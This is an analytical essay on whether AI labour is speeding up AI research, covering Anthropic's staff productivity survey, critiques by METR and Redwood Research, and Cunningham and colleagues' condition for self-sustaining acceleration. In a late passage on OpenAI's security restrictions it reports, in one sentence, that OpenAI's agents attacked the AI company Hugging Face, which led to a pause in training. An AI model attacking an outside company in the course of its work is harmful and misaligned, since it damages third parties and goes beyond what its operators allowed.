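In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that programmers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

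METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before AI could do all of it.

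Other estimates are lower than fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and an early 2025 experiment that found AI tools made experienced programmers less productive. According to a blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, engineers' productivity might not double even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

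One of Anthropic's examples shows how hard it is to value the extra work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic presents this as work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it didn't save four years of research time. The fixes were useful but may not have affected the pace of AI progress.

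Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. Their solution did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that companies use, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

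Anthropic also tested models' research judgement at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Mythos Preview proposed a better next step in 64% of these cases, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025, as judged by another Claude model. Cunningham and colleagues list this among the best evidence for acceleration. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence that the models improved, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice was poor.

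Outside the laboratories, the code-hosting platform GitHub recorded about a billion code changes in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. Yet in a survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The code counts and the survey cover different periods and kinds of work, so they can't give a ratio of activity to results, but they are a reason not to use activity as a measure of results.

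### From staff productivity to overall progress

Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would not show how much faster AI improves. Anthropic estimated that staff productivity would have to rise about 40-fold to double overall progress, roughly ten times the increase it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, guessing that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast.

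If the speed of progress is a power of staff productivity, Anthropic's estimate implies an exponent of about 0.19 and Redwood Research's implies 0.43. A genuine fourfold gain in productivity would then make progress 1.3 times as fast under Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast under Redwood's. The larger speedup should become visible within a year or so, but the smaller one would be easy to miss. Neither estimate is based on measuring how research changed when staff became more productive.

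### A condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of this problem by working out how large the effect would have to be. They ask when acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. In their model, more efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if

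return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

or, in symbols,

r × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

R is research effort, C is capability and A is algorithmic efficiency. Each ε (epsilon) is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. The first term is the familiar r, or λ/β. If the other two terms multiply to 1, the condition reduces to r being above 1.

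To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues define capability so that each additional ECI point multiplies it by about 2.72. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and compute for experiments have each been growing about threefold a year. They use the relation between ECI scores and training compute to estimate the last term at 6.5, which means that making algorithms 2.72 times as efficient adds 6.5 points.

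The remaining term, ε(R,C), must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%, as a continuous rate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To roughly estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released alongside Claude Code and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the time of the earlier model, and use the fourfold gain from Anthropic's staff survey as the benefit at the time of the later one. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4 by 16 gives 0.087, or a gain of about 9% per point.

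If each ECI point raises research effort by 9%, the loop falls well short of sustaining itself. A tenfold improvement in algorithms would add 15 ECI points, which would raise research effort less than fourfold. With r at 1, research effort would have to rise tenfold to keep progress at the same pace. Over those 16 points, staff would have needed a nearly twelvefold gain to reach that threshold.

### How firm is the 9%?

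The next table changes one input at a time. All percentages are continuous rates.

| Change to the calculation | Gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% |
| Capability responds half as strongly to better algorithms | 31% | 9% |
| Staff gain is twofold | 15% | 4% |
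| Staff gain is fourfold, but labour is a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 17% |

Two of these changes would reverse the conclusion. The tenfold rate comes from a 2026 estimate that counts improvements in every stage of AI development. If that estimate is right, r is about 2.1 and the loop may already sustain itself. The last row matters because the condition depends on the gain from the *next* point, and 9% is an average over the whole period. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. This seems likely to me, since early coding agents needed far more help than those of 2026.

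The survey figure biases the calculation in the opposite direction, because it is probably too high and measures only how much faster people do their own tasks, while research effort also includes compute. The figure is also for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8, so the calculation combines one model's benefit with another model's score.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest measuring the gain per point from spending. If companies buy each input in proportion to what it contributes, then

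ε(R,C) = γ × S

where S is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. The exponent γ (gamma) compares more capable AI researchers with more numerous ones, and older data put it between 0.15 and 0.3. Reaching 0.15 would then require companies to spend at least half of their research budget on running AI researchers, and at the lower value of γ even the whole budget would hardly be enough. A gain of 9% would require a share of 29% to 58%, but Cunningham and colleagues think the actual share is still small compared with those of staff and experiments.

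The two methods therefore give different results. Staff may be exaggerating their gains, or γ may be out of date because it predates modern agents. Companies might also be getting much more from AI researchers than they pay for, which would explain why they are expanding their use so quickly.

The effect of better algorithms on capability is uncertain for another reason. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise the ECI as much as an equal increase in training compute would. If many advances help only at larger scales, as experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest, this assumption fails when compute stops growing. In an extreme version of the model, better algorithms help only up to a level set by the available compute. Beyond that level, the last term in the condition is zero, and no gain in research productivity could sustain an acceleration.

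### Why more labour may not have shown up yet

A rise in AI labour takes months to affect new models, because researchers have to finish much of their work before a months-long training run begins. Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research in February 2026, and OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours than its staff until June. Most of the research behind the models of mid-2026 therefore dates from before the steepest rise in AI labour.

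The expected effect is also small at first. If an agent did as much research in a day as a human researcher, OpenAI's 3.1 agent-days per human day would make its research labour 4.1 times as large. With Forethought's median λ of 0.3 for labour alone, software would improve about 1.5 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress, overall progress would be about 26% faster, and three months at that pace would add less than a month of extra progress. We would therefore expect steady progress in 2026 even if AI labour were already useful, so steady progress that year is weak evidence against a later acceleration.

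The companies report bottlenecks in their own work, though nobody has measured how much these slow progress. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing more code, and staff now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Agents have also removed some obstacles. Several OpenAI teams held regular sessions to help researchers fix failing experiments, but attendance has fallen so far that one team has stopped holding them.

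OpenAI's security restrictions give some indication of how scarce compute is. On 7 August, the company restricted work on its new Astra model because early evidence suggested the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, although any company would try to keep such expensive chips in use.

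The same restrictions make the test harder to interpret. OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Any slowdown in its results from late 2026 could come from safety decisions rather than diminishing returns to research.

Diminishing returns are the hardest explanation to check, because AI may be using up the easy improvements in the tasks it does best. On Anthropic's standard test of making training code run faster, Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The parts of research that AI doesn't improve would soon limit the gain from further speed-ups, as in Benjamin Jones's model, so progress could accelerate for a while and then slow again, a pattern Cunningham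 and colleagues call a growth spurt.

If delay is the main explanation, capability should grow faster as models built with the research of 2026 appear, even if AI labour stops growing. If bottlenecks or diminishing returns dominate, the number of agents could keep growing without changing the trend much. Cunningham and colleagues suggest distinguishing bottlenecks from diminishing returns by asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If doubling either one alone would speed up progress by 10% but doubling both would speed it up by 60%, a shortage of one is holding back the other. If even doubling both would add little, diminishing returns are the likelier cause. The answers would still be opinions, with the same weakness as the surveys of staff productivity.
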